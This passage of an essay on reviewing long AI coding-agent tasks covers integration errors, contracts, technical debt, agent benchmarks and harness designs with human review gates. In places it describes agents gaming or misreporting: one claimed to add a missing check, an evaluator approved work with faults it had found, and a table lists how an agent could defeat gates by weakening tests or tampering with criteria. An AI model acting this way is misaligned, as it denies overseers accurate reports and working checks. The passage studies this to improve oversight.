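The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarizes Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz found that interface faults came mainly from communication errors between teams rather than within them. Functions that were present but incorrect made up 52% of Voyager's faults and 47% of Galileo's, so interface faults accounted for at most about half of the faults on either spacecraft. The finding about teams is relevant even when one agent does all the work, because different people may review its stages.

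### What the gates leave behind

Stricter gates may not help much, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in ten stages, of which 70 are local (each within one stage) and 30 are integration errors. If the gates catch 80% of the local errors and 10% of the integration errors, 14 local errors and 27 integration errors remain. A final review of the whole service that catches 60% of these 41 errors leaves about 16.

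| Gates | Local errors left | Integration errors left | Total before final review | Total after final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 27 | 41 | 16 |
| Catch 90% of local errors | 7 | 27 | 34 | 14 |
| Catch 50% of integration errors | 14 | 15 | 29 | 12 |

If the gates missed half as many local errors, only seven fewer errors would reach the final review, and 27 would still reach it even if the gates caught every local error. The 60% catch rate for the final review may be optimistic, because it is about the median that Boehm and Basili reported for peer reviews, and such reviews usually cover much less than 200 hours of work.

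The gates also raise integration errors from 30% of the total to 66%. If the AT&T reviews caught errors at the rates in this example, the 33% share among faults found in testing in Perry and Stieg's survey would correspond to only 10% before review. The 30% used here may therefore be too high for some projects. With 10 integration errors out of 100 instead of 30, a total of 27 errors would remain after the gates and about 11 after the final review.

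The number of places to look also grows quickly. A chain of ten stages has nine interfaces between neighbors but 45 possible pairs of stages, and a chain of twenty has 190 pairs, since $n$ stages form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. At ten minutes a pair, checking all of them would take 7.5 expert-hours for ten stages and nearly 32 for twenty, so doubling the number of stages more than quadruples the review time.

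Checking only adjacent stages takes much less time but would miss the time-zone mismatch, because pricing comes between metering (stage 4) and invoicing (stage 6). A better plan is to list the pairs of stages that use each other's data and check those. If 15 of the 45 pairs do, checking them takes two and a half hours. The list can still omit pairs that share only a resource, such as a database that both stages slow down.

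### Contracts between parts

An explicit contract lets a reviewer compare two parts without reading either in full. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part's contract states what it needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what it will do if it gets that (the guarantee). Write $\langle a \rangle\, X\, \langle b \rangle$ to mean that part $X$ ensures $b$ whenever $a$ holds. Let $M$ be metering, $I$ invoicing and $M \parallel I$ the two running together. Then

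$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M\, \langle g \rangle \qquad \langle g \rangle\, I\, \langle p \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M \parallel I\, \langle p \rangle}$$

If metering always ensures $g$, and invoicing ensures $p$ whenever $g$ holds, the two together always ensure $p$.

Here $p$ is the requirement that all usage appear on the invoice for the month in which it happened, by the customer's local time. Metering guarantees that every record carries Greenwich time, but invoicing assumes local time. Because these don't match, the rule doesn't apply, and a reviewer can see this by comparing two sentences instead of thousands of lines of code. The fix is to have invoicing convert the times.

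The rule can fail if two parts depend on each other. Suppose the invoicing part will finalize an invoice once payment clears, and the payments part will collect the money once the invoice is final. Both parts meet their contracts, but no customer ever pays. To rule this out, someone also has to show that one part can act first.

A contract only helps if someone enforces it; NASA had a written rule about units, and the program broke it. Automatic checks on every file could miss such an error, because plain numbers don't show whether they are in newtons or pounds, and a wrong unit can easily produce a believable number. Comparing the number with an independent source is more reliable. NASA's investigators thought that an early comparison of the spacecraft's own calculations with the tracking data might have exposed the fault.

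Contracts also leave out assumptions their writers took for granted. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values and check each one against the limits of the equipment. An agent can draft such a list with little effort, but the assumption that causes trouble is often one that nobody thought to write down, and the agent may miss it too.

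The programmers in Perry and Stieg's survey named formal specifications as the best prevention for 18% of the faults from badly structured interfaces and 14% of the unexpected dependencies. They more often chose walk-throughs, in which people trace how the parts of the application interact (26% and 29%). It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) describes a 1991 study of four products in which structured design methods reduced interface misunderstandings but not mistakes about what a system or module was supposed to do. Contracts probably have the same limit, since both sides of an interface can agree on the wrong thing.

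### Modular design and tests of the whole

Modular design reduces the number of interfaces that need a contract. If the ten billing stages communicated only through one documented data model, the company would have about ten connections to check instead of 45 pairs. However, a mistake in the data model could then affect every stage. Engineers can also trust a module too much. Ariane's engineers left the inertial reference system out of the simulation partly because it was a self-contained unit with a good record.

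Continuous integration combines each new change with the rest of the system and reruns the tests. The billing company could start this at stage 6, when there is enough code to turn usage into an invoice. One test might record usage by a customer in Los Angeles at 8 p.m. on January 31, when it is already February in Greenwich, and check that the charge appears on the January invoice. The test would take a few minutes to write and very little computing to run after every change, but someone has to think of that case first.

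An end-to-end review can find cases that nobody wrote a test for. The reviewer could follow five customers from recorded usage to payment, including one who changes plan mid-month and one who gets a refund, without reading all 200 hours of work. If this took three hours, it would add 15% to the 20 expert-hours of stage reviews. A task twice as long might not need twice as many customers, so review time could grow more slowly than task length. The review would still miss faults that affect none of the chosen customers.

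Who takes part in a review also matters. NASA's investigators recommended that navigators attend major reviews, because they used the output of other teams. The Ariane investigators wanted reviews to include outsiders, and asked reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that someone had done the verification. For the billing service, the people who approve metering should include someone who knows what invoicing will do with the records.

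A single review at the end also catches errors late. If the company starts with a minimum viable product, as GAO recommends for weapons, the reviewer can trace a test customer through it early and repeat the trace as the agent adds features.

### Agents working on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can avoid integration errors when they work in parallel. In each of its 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries, two agents add different features to the same code. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a version that contained all of them, but the features often require changes to the same lines. Each agent works in its own copy and can't see the other's, though the two can exchange messages. The researchers then merge the results and run the tests for both features.

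Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages between the agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly improve overall success. Agreeing on who would edit which lines didn't ensure that the agents' changes would work together. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use, and the combined code failed. A reviewer who checked only that the code merged without conflicts would have missed the failure.

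Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other carried on as if that work weren't happening. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. For example, one agent reported that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge. Poor communication explained the remaining 26%. The researchers suggest that agents should exchange evidence that the other can verify, such as the exact lines where a function begins and what inputs it takes.

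Success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because more features have to work. If each agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual fall was steeper, which suggests that coordination also got harder, although the sample is small.

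These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better. The researchers also chose features that were likely to conflict and kept each agent from seeing the other's code. An agent that builds the billing service one stage at a time can read its earlier work, so it is closer to the single agent in the study. That is a reason to avoid running dependent stages in parallel unless the time saved is worth the extra checking.

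Parallel agents had more success on a larger project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation.

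Although the agents had access to shared code and ran extensive tests, new features frequently broke old ones near the end of the project, so Carlini added continuous integration with stricter rules to protect working code. Even then, attempts to remove the compiler's last limitations often broke something else.

When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test compiled more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let different agents fix different bugs.

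Even after this, some pairs of files failed together although each file worked alone, so testing files individually could not find these faults. Carlini had to use delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing case to find the smallest combination that still fails.

The billing company could use its old billing system in the same way. It could run last month's usage through both systems, then replace one old component at a time with the agent's version and compare the invoices. If replacing metering and invoicing separately caused no errors but replacing both did, the reviewer would know which two stages to read together. This method requires an old system that follows nearly the same rules and can exchange data with the new parts, so it wouldn't work when an agent is building something entirely new.

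## Technical debt that builds up behind passed reviews

The time-zone mismatch in the billing service would put charges on the wrong invoice from the first month. Other flaws do no harm until someone has to change the code. Programmers call these technical debt, a term that *Managing Technical Debt* traces to a 1992 report by Ward Cunningham, who compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. The debt lets a team deliver sooner, and the team repays it by rewriting the code once it understands the problem better. Until then, the interest is the extra work required by every change that touches the imperfect code.

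Taking on technical debt can be sensible. A company testing a minimum viable product on a few customers may prefer rough code, since it might throw the code away. Hidden debt is more dangerous, and reviews are bad at finding it because they check whether a deliverable works now, whereas the harm from debt depends on changes that nobody has requested yet.

### Three copies of a tax rule

Suppose the billing agent needs the same tax rule in three stages. The pricing code uses it to show customers an estimate, the invoicing code to add tax to the bill, and the payments code to calculate the tax to return with a refund. The agent writes the rule in 40 lines and copies them into the other two stages. Each reviewer checks a few amounts, finds them correct and approves the stage. None of them has a reason to search the earlier stages for the same code.

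A year later, the tax rate rises from 8% to 9%. The agent updates pricing and invoicing but misses the copy in payments. A customer refunded for a $1,000 charge gets back $80 in tax instead of $90. The tests for payments still pass because they expect the old rate.

If the agent has a chance $p$ of missing each copy, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one of $k$ copies is

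$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 5\%$, this is 14% for three copies and 40% for ten.

Merging the copies is worthwhile if $nd > R$, where $R$ is the cost of merging them, $d$ is the extra cost they add to each later change and $n$ is the expected number of changes. At the earlier prices, merging costs $60, made up of $10 for an hour of agent work and $50 for half an hour of review. With three copies, a reviewer might spend an extra 20 minutes on each change in the law, which costs $33. The extra 9% risk of missing a copy adds about $46 if a mistake costs $500 to fix. The total is about $79 per change, so the merge would pay for itself the first time the law changed.

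### What poor code costs human teams

*Code Red* (Tornhill, 2022) analysed 30,737 files from 39 companies' production codebases, combining the source code with its edit history and the teams' records of reported issues. Low-quality code had 15 times as many defects as high-quality code. Issues in it took 124% longer to resolve on average, and the longest took nine times as long as the longest in high-quality code. Such unpredictable delays make milestones especially hard to plan, because a schedule can more easily allow for work that is consistently slow.

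These differences probably overstate the harm that poor code causes. Code that calculates tax in forty countries will be more complicated than a login page and have more bugs, even if excellent programmers write both. Tornhill also works for CodeScene, whose tool was used for the analysis.

### Agents that have to extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in code that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own shortcuts. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent receives new requirements and keeps its files but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. The second step requires support for JavaScript and C++, and the fifth for Go, Rust and Java.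 An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool would have to rework much of it twice.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. For a function $f$ with $L(f)$ lines and cyclomatic complexity $CC(f)$, which counts the independent paths through it, the formula is

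$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{CC(f) > 10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}, \qquad m(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}$$

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last step, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, partly because the agent had written nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of one shared helper. None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier steps, at 14.8% of the steps.

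Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in those projects, and its erosion grew about five times as fast per step. The difference in growth rate is less convincing than the differences in erosion and verbosity themselves, because the steps aren't the same size. Each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a young program, while for the open-source projects the researchers sampled up to 30 edits from each project's history.

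When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid common bad habits, such as huge functions and variables used only once, both scores fell sharply, but the program still got worse from step to step. The share of steps that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Some of the improvement in the scores may be superficial, since the instructions named several of the patterns that the scores penalise.

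Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* gives results for newer models, and the table compares some of them with the human projects. "Effort" is a setting for how much computation the model uses.

| Code written by | Steps passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | Not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
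| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The newer models write less padding. GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort scored below the human average for verbosity, but the comparison is rough because the benchmark's published list of wasteful patterns has grown since the original study. Erosion has hardly improved since GPT-5.5. More effort lowered both verbosity and erosion scores for Astra and Opus 5.5, but it cost about three to four times as much per step.

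### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers often reject changes that pass their project's tests. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes with automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed some of the human-written changes that the projects had originally merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

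Only some of those rejections were about technical debt. The maintainers rejected some changes because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally respond to comments and try again. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. METR's earlier comparison of tests with human judgment used much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17 in this study, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model.

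Newer models seem to do better, though the evidence is thin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which a solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. LLM Stats lists a score of 46.3% for the later Claude Fable 5 but doesn't specify which set of tasks it covers, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

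### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

Benchmarks don't include the people who might clean up after an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file, and compared the change in each project with the change over the same months in similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor.

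In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. The decline in quality lasted. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, while duplication did not change significantly. Much of the increase came from the projects' growth. When the researchers adjusted for project size, the increase in warnings disappeared, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

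A second model estimated how debt affected later work. The paper reports that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%. Its fitted coefficient of −0.718 implies a smaller effect if, as the rest of the analysis suggests, both quantities are logarithms:

$$1 - 2^{-0.718} \approx 39\%$$

By the same calculation, the 42% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial gain. He and colleagues also doubt that debt explains the whole slowdown, and suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor when it frustrated them.

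The study is good evidence that complexity rose in these projects, but weaker evidence about a company with regular reviews. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the tools predate agents that could work alone for days.

### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

More complicated code matters to the owner only if it makes later work harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested whether agent-written code does this, using pairs of linked changes. An agent made the second change, starting from either a person's or an agent's version of the first. Agents failed more often when they started from an agent's version, with gaps in success of up to 13.1%. Standard measures of maintainability generally didn't explain the gaps.

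A gap like this could arise because the inherited code works but is hard to change, or because it is already broken. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agents' own. The experiment covered five coding systems, each with two models, and nearly 2,000 pairs of attempts.

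| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Success here means that the new change works and every earlier test still passes. Agents almost never repaired failures they inherited, so those attempts count as failures in the table even if the new change worked. Inherited failures also made agents 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new change. When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests, building on it was no harder than building on the developers' code. The size of the agent's earlier changes didn't predict later failures either.

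In one project, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developer's fix covered the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. The agent later solved another task when it started from the developer's version, but failed the same task when it started from its own.

This is the best evidence that ugly code matters less to agents than broken code does. However, the sequences were three changes long, the typical change by a developer was 17 lines, and half of the projects had fewer than 1,800 lines. Debt from 200 hours of work could have different effects. The study also measured how hard the code was for an agent to change, not how much time a person would need to review the change, and reviewers' time is scarcer.

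### What a gate could measure

Reviewers can't look for every kind of debt. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) draws on records of code fixes, developers' conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews to identify 87 types of quality issue that developers attribute to AI-generated code. A gate needs a few easy measurements instead, but an agent can do well on any of them without making the code easier to change.

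| Measure | How to take it | How an agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Search automatically for repeated passages | Keep each copy too short or too different to match |
| Complexity | Count the paths through each function | Split a tangled function into pieces that make sense only together |
| Earlier behaviour | Rerun the tests from every earlier stage | Weaken or delete the tests |
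| Trial change | Have a fresh agent make a small change to a copy of the project | Prepare for that change and no other |

SonarQube, the tool used in the Cursor study, usually counts a passage as duplicated only if at least ten statements or 100 words and symbols match. It would probably find three identical copies of the 40-line tax rule but not three copies of an eight-statement rule. Removing duplicates can also do harm if two rules match only by coincidence, because a later change to one will then wrongly change the other.

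Complexity scores are easy to lower. An agent could split one function with a complexity of 24 into three with complexities of 9, 9 and 8. If no other function in the program exceeded 10, erosion would fall to zero, though a reader would still have to follow all three to understand any of them. Erosion also predicted failures poorly across the runs in SlopCodeBench, where its correlation with the next step's pass rate was −0.018, compared with −0.212 for the number of lines. The number of lines also predicted the next step's cost fairly well, with a correlation of 0.502. But a program may be long because it does more, so I would use these scores to choose what a person reads rather than as exit criteria.

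The trend in technical debt may be more useful than its current level, because it compares a project with its own past. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) compares how fast debt grows between releases in human-driven and agent-driven versions of the same projects. At a checkpoint, a reviewer could ask, for example, why duplication had doubled since the last stage while the number of features had risen by a tenth.

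Rerunning the earlier tests should come first, given the results from Pan and colleagues, and it takes no expert time when everything passes. The agents in that study never saw the tests that exposed their failures, so the company should keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code may be based on the same misunderstandings as the code.

A trial change comes closest to measuring the debt directly. After stage 7, the reviewer could ask a fresh agent to raise the tax rate from July 1, then check whether estimates, invoices and refunds all used the new rate. This would expose the three copies before the law changed. Two hours of agent work and half an hour of review would cost $70. The reviewer should choose the change after the stage is finished, and use a different one at each gate, so that the building agent can't prepare for it.

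One trial is weak evidence because agents' results vary from run to run. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, one system solved 43% of the first tasks in one run and 50% in another, though both runs started from identical code. Three or four small trials after the most important stages would be more informative than one trial at every gate.

### If agents can cheaply rewrite code

Debt might matter much less if an agent can replace bad code whenever it gets in the way. At the billing example's prices, the agent could rewrite the whole invoicing stage in 20 hours for $200. Real agents can be cheaper still for small programs. GPT-6 Astra's average cost on SlopCodeBench was between $1.33 and $3.87 per step, depending on effort. Pan and colleagues found that working code written by an agent was as good a starting point as code written by a person, which also supports the objection. When agents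 succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on their own code.

However, someone has to review the replacement. A quick review of 3,000 new lines would cost as much as the rewrite, and an inspection at the pace Nichols recommends would cost $1,500. Some of what the reviewers learned about the old code would also no longer apply. A company that rewrites often could therefore save agent-hours but use more expert-hours, unless its tests are good enough to replace most of the reading.

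Good tests also make a rewrite safe, because old code often contains decisions that nobody recorded elsewhere. Suppose the reviewer at stage 1 missed the rule that customers who downgrade keep their old plan until the month ends, and a programmer later fixed the mistake directly in the pricing code. An agent that rewrote pricing from the original requirements would bring the mistake back, and the old tests would catch it only if the programmer had added one for that case.

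Rewriting the code can't fix technical debt that has spread beyond it. If the data model stores one address per customer, the agent can add room for a second in minutes, but the company still has to ask thousands of existing customers where their other offices are. Changing the invoice format could break other companies' software that depends on it. The billing company could therefore tolerate untidy code in the pricing stage, if that code has thorough tests, and spend more of its reviewers' time on the data model and the invoice format before customers start using them.

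## How agent systems divide long tasks into reviewable stages

A reviewer can examine the data model before customers depend on it only if the agent stops at the right moment and hands over something readable. Arranging this is the job of a harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, starts its sessions, saves its files and controls when it must wait for a person. Harnesses differ, but a run with human reviews usually follows steps like these:

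1. A person and the agent write a specification of what the finished work must do, and the person approves it.
2. The agent writes a plan that divides the work into stages, each with a deliverable and exit criteria. The person approves the plan.
3. The agent splits the next stage into subtasks.
4. The agent does each subtask, tests it and saves the result. It asks permission before any action that nobody can undo.
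5. The agent checks the whole deliverable against the exit criteria and fixes what it can.
6. The harness saves the state of the run, including the files, the test data and a log of progress and decisions.
7. The agent sends the reviewer the deliverable, the evidence for each criterion and a list of known problems.
8. The reviewer decides. After "continue", the agent returns to step 3 for the next stage. After "revise", it returns to step 4 with the reviewer's comments. "Hold" leaves the saved state untouched until someone resumes the run, and "stop" ends it. If the work is a bad base for repairs, the harness can roll back to an earlier saved state instead.

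### One stage of the billing service

Stage 7 covers the payments code. Its exit criteria require the code to charge 100 test invoices correctly, never charge a customer twice, and return the right tax with every refund. The agent splits the stage into eight subtasks. The first connects the code to the payment company's test system, where no real money moves.

During the self-check, the agent simulates a dropped connection. The code gets no reply and charges the card again. The agent fixes this by attaching the same reference number to both attempts, so the payment company can recognise the repeat. The harness saves the state, and the reviewer receives a one-page report with a result for each criterion and a command that reruns the tests. The report also includes a question about refunds to expired cards, which the specification doesn't cover.

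The reviewer reruns the double-charge test, decides that refunds for double charges should become account credit, and chooses "revise". The agent resumes from the saved state and makes the change in an hour. The reviewer then approves the stage.

A rollback would suit a deeper mistake. Suppose the agent had stored card numbers in the company's own database during the second subtask, and all six later subtasks relied on them. Restoring the state saved after the first subtask might discard 17 hours of agent work, worth $170. Two hours of an expert's time costs more than that, and a reviewer could easily spend longer than two hours confirming that a repair had removed every copy of the numbers.

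### Documents that replace the agent's memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long task may span several sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two resulting failures. Some agents tried to build a whole application at once and reached the text limit halfway through, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

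Anthropic addressed the problem by having the first session write the records that later sessions would need. When the task was to build a copy of the claude.ai website, these records included a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and all marked as failing. Each later session made incremental progress and left working code and an updated log.

OpenAI's version is a single document called an execution plan. *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, a set of instructions from one of OpenAI's code repositories, requires one for any work likely to take more than about an hour. A newcomer must be able to follow the plan without any other document, and each milestone must be independently verifiable. The agent records its progress, surprises, decisions and results as it works. Vaughan (2026), in *The ExecPlan Pattern*, reports that such plans have supported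 seven-hour sessions from one prompt, and that an agent using a four-file variant worked for 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. These figures don't measure whether the code was correct. For most users, OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends a simpler planning mode, in which the agent asks questions before it writes any code.

GitHub's Spec Kit is a free toolkit for specification-first, or spec-driven, development. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes four phases. First, a person explains what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a specification. Second, the person adds technical constraints, and the agent writes a plan. Third, the agent breaks the plan into tasks small enough to test separately. Fourth, the agent writes the code. GitHub's *Spec Kit*, now at version 1.0.0, also has a step that compares the code with the specification, plan and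 task list, and adds any unfinished work as new tasks.

Separate documents help when different people review them. The finance reviewer could check the rule on downgrades in the billing specification without reading about databases. But an approved document doesn't guarantee that the code will match it, and *From Prompt to Process* (2026) identifies Spec Kit's dependence on the agent's interpretation as the tool's biggest weakness.

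In March 2026, Anthropic described a newer harness with three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification, a builder writes the application, and an evaluator tests it. The first version divided the builder's work into "sprints" of one feature each.

| Design | Main records | Who drafts the exit criteria | Required human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Feature list, progress file, saved versions of the code | The agent in the first session | None |
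| Anthropic, 2026, first version | Specification, a contract for each sprint | The builder and the evaluator | None |
| OpenAI execution plan | One plan that the agent keeps updating | Usually the agent | None between milestones |
| Spec Kit's built-in workflow | Specification, plan, task list | The agent, from a person's description | After the specification and after the plan |

### Where a stage should end

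These designs mostly end a stage when a deliverable is ready. The company could instead pause the agent after a fixed time, which limits how much unreviewed work can accumulate. But the agent might be halfway through a function when the time runs out, leaving the reviewer nothing to test. Ending a stage with a deliverable avoids this problem, but a stage planned for 20 hours could run for 60.

Stages can also end just before a risky step, such as changing a data format that other stages use. This puts reviews where mistakes would do more damage, but someone has to predict which steps are risky. The billing company could combine the methods by ending each stage at its deliverable, pausing any stage that reaches 30 hours, and requiring approval before the agent touches live customer data.

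Some stages exist to help the agent rather than the reviewer. Anthropic's builder needed sprints to stay on track when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5. On Opus 4.6 it worked coherently for more than two hours without them, so Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the run. It concluded that an evaluator is worth using only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly warns that a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date as models improve.

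Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so today's agents may need even fewer stages. The owner would still have some reasons for human review, though, because even a stronger model couldn't follow the downgrade rule if nobody had written it down.

### Whether the agent waits for the reviewer

A blocking review stops the agent until the reviewer decides, while a non-blocking review lets it keep working and deal with comments when they arrive. Spec Kit supports blocking reviews, and GitHub's *Workflows* describes how its built-in workflow pauses after the specification and the plan, but not after the task list or the finished code. Rejecting the specification or the plan ends the run by default, but a team can set the workflow to retry instead or add more gates.

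OpenAI's execution-plan instructions, by contrast, have the agent start the next milestone without asking. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that took this approach much further. Over five months, agents wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and few gates blocked a merge because the team thought corrections took little effort while waiting wasted a lot of time.

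The team could hardly have read all the code. At the 200 lines an hour Nichols recommends for inspections, a million lines would take 5,000 hours, about twice the working time of the three engineers who started the project. The team estimates that it built the product in a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used it. But Lopopolo doesn't report how many errors escaped. The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated much of that work. Lopopolo adds that merging with so few gates would be irresponsible for a team whose agents produced less.

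For the billing service, suppose a reviewer takes $d$ hours to respond and rejects a deliverable with probability $p$, and an agent-hour costs $w$. A blocking review delays the task by $d$ hours, while a non-blocking review wastes at most $pdw$ of agent work on average. If reviewers take eight hours, reject 30% of deliverables, and an agent-hour costs $10, the expected waste is at most $24 per review. Over nine reviews, the company can avoid 72 hours of waiting by risking an expected loss of at most $216 in agent work.

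This calculation leaves out the expert time needed to review the replacement work. It also assumes that the harness saved the state before the agent moved on and that the new work had no effects outside the project. A blocking review is therefore better before migration or deployment, and perhaps after the data model stage.

### Who writes the exit criteria

The agent often knows best what a program can test, while the owner knows what matters to the business. In Anthropic's sprint harness, the builder and the evaluator had to agree on a "sprint contract" before any coding. The builder proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator raised objections until they agreed. In one project to build an application for making video games, a single sprint had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the application as a person would and failed the sprint if any score fell below a set threshold.

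When one agent built the game maker alone, the games didn't respond to the player's controls. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The contracts may have helped, but the harness also had a planner and repeated rounds of testing, and this was only one comparison.

A separate evaluator doesn't make the criteria independent of the agent, since the evaluator and the agent may be the same model with different instructions. Anthropic found that agents tend to rate their own work favourably, and that a separate evaluator is easier to make critical. Even so, early on its evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer had to compare the evaluator's judgments with a human's and rewrite its instructions several times.

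The owner can judge the work by a firmer standard if it comes from something the agent didn't create. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) shows how to replace an old investment program. The agent writes an overview of the old program, a design for the new one and a validation plan, and updates the execution plan after each phase. Engineers check facts that the agent can't infer from the code, such as which jobs really run. The main test is to run both programs on the same data and compare the outputs, as the billing company could do with its old system.

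For parts with no old system to copy, the owner could write a few criteria about the business and let the agent add technical ones. Once work has started, a person should approve any change to the criteria, because the agent could otherwise weaken one that it can't meet.

### Evidence the reviewer can check

The reviewer also needs evidence that the deliverable meets the criteria. The output of the tests is stronger evidence than an agent's statement that they all passed, and a command that reruns them is stronger still. Lopopolo's agents can record one video of a bug and another of the application working after the fix, and a reviewer can watch both without reading any code.

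Automatic checks can remove many errors before a person reviews the work. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a case by Abenhaim in which an agent changed a codebase of 717,725 lines. Checks of the specification and the code fixed 201 defects before anyone ran the program, though that number doesn't indicate how many remained. In *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), checking each phase against the existing code raised average quality by only 0.15 on a five-point scale, over 128 runs covering 32 features. A language model judged the quality, and the existing tests passed almost every time with the checks in place, so the gain may not mean fewer serious errors.

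### Controls that the agent can ignore

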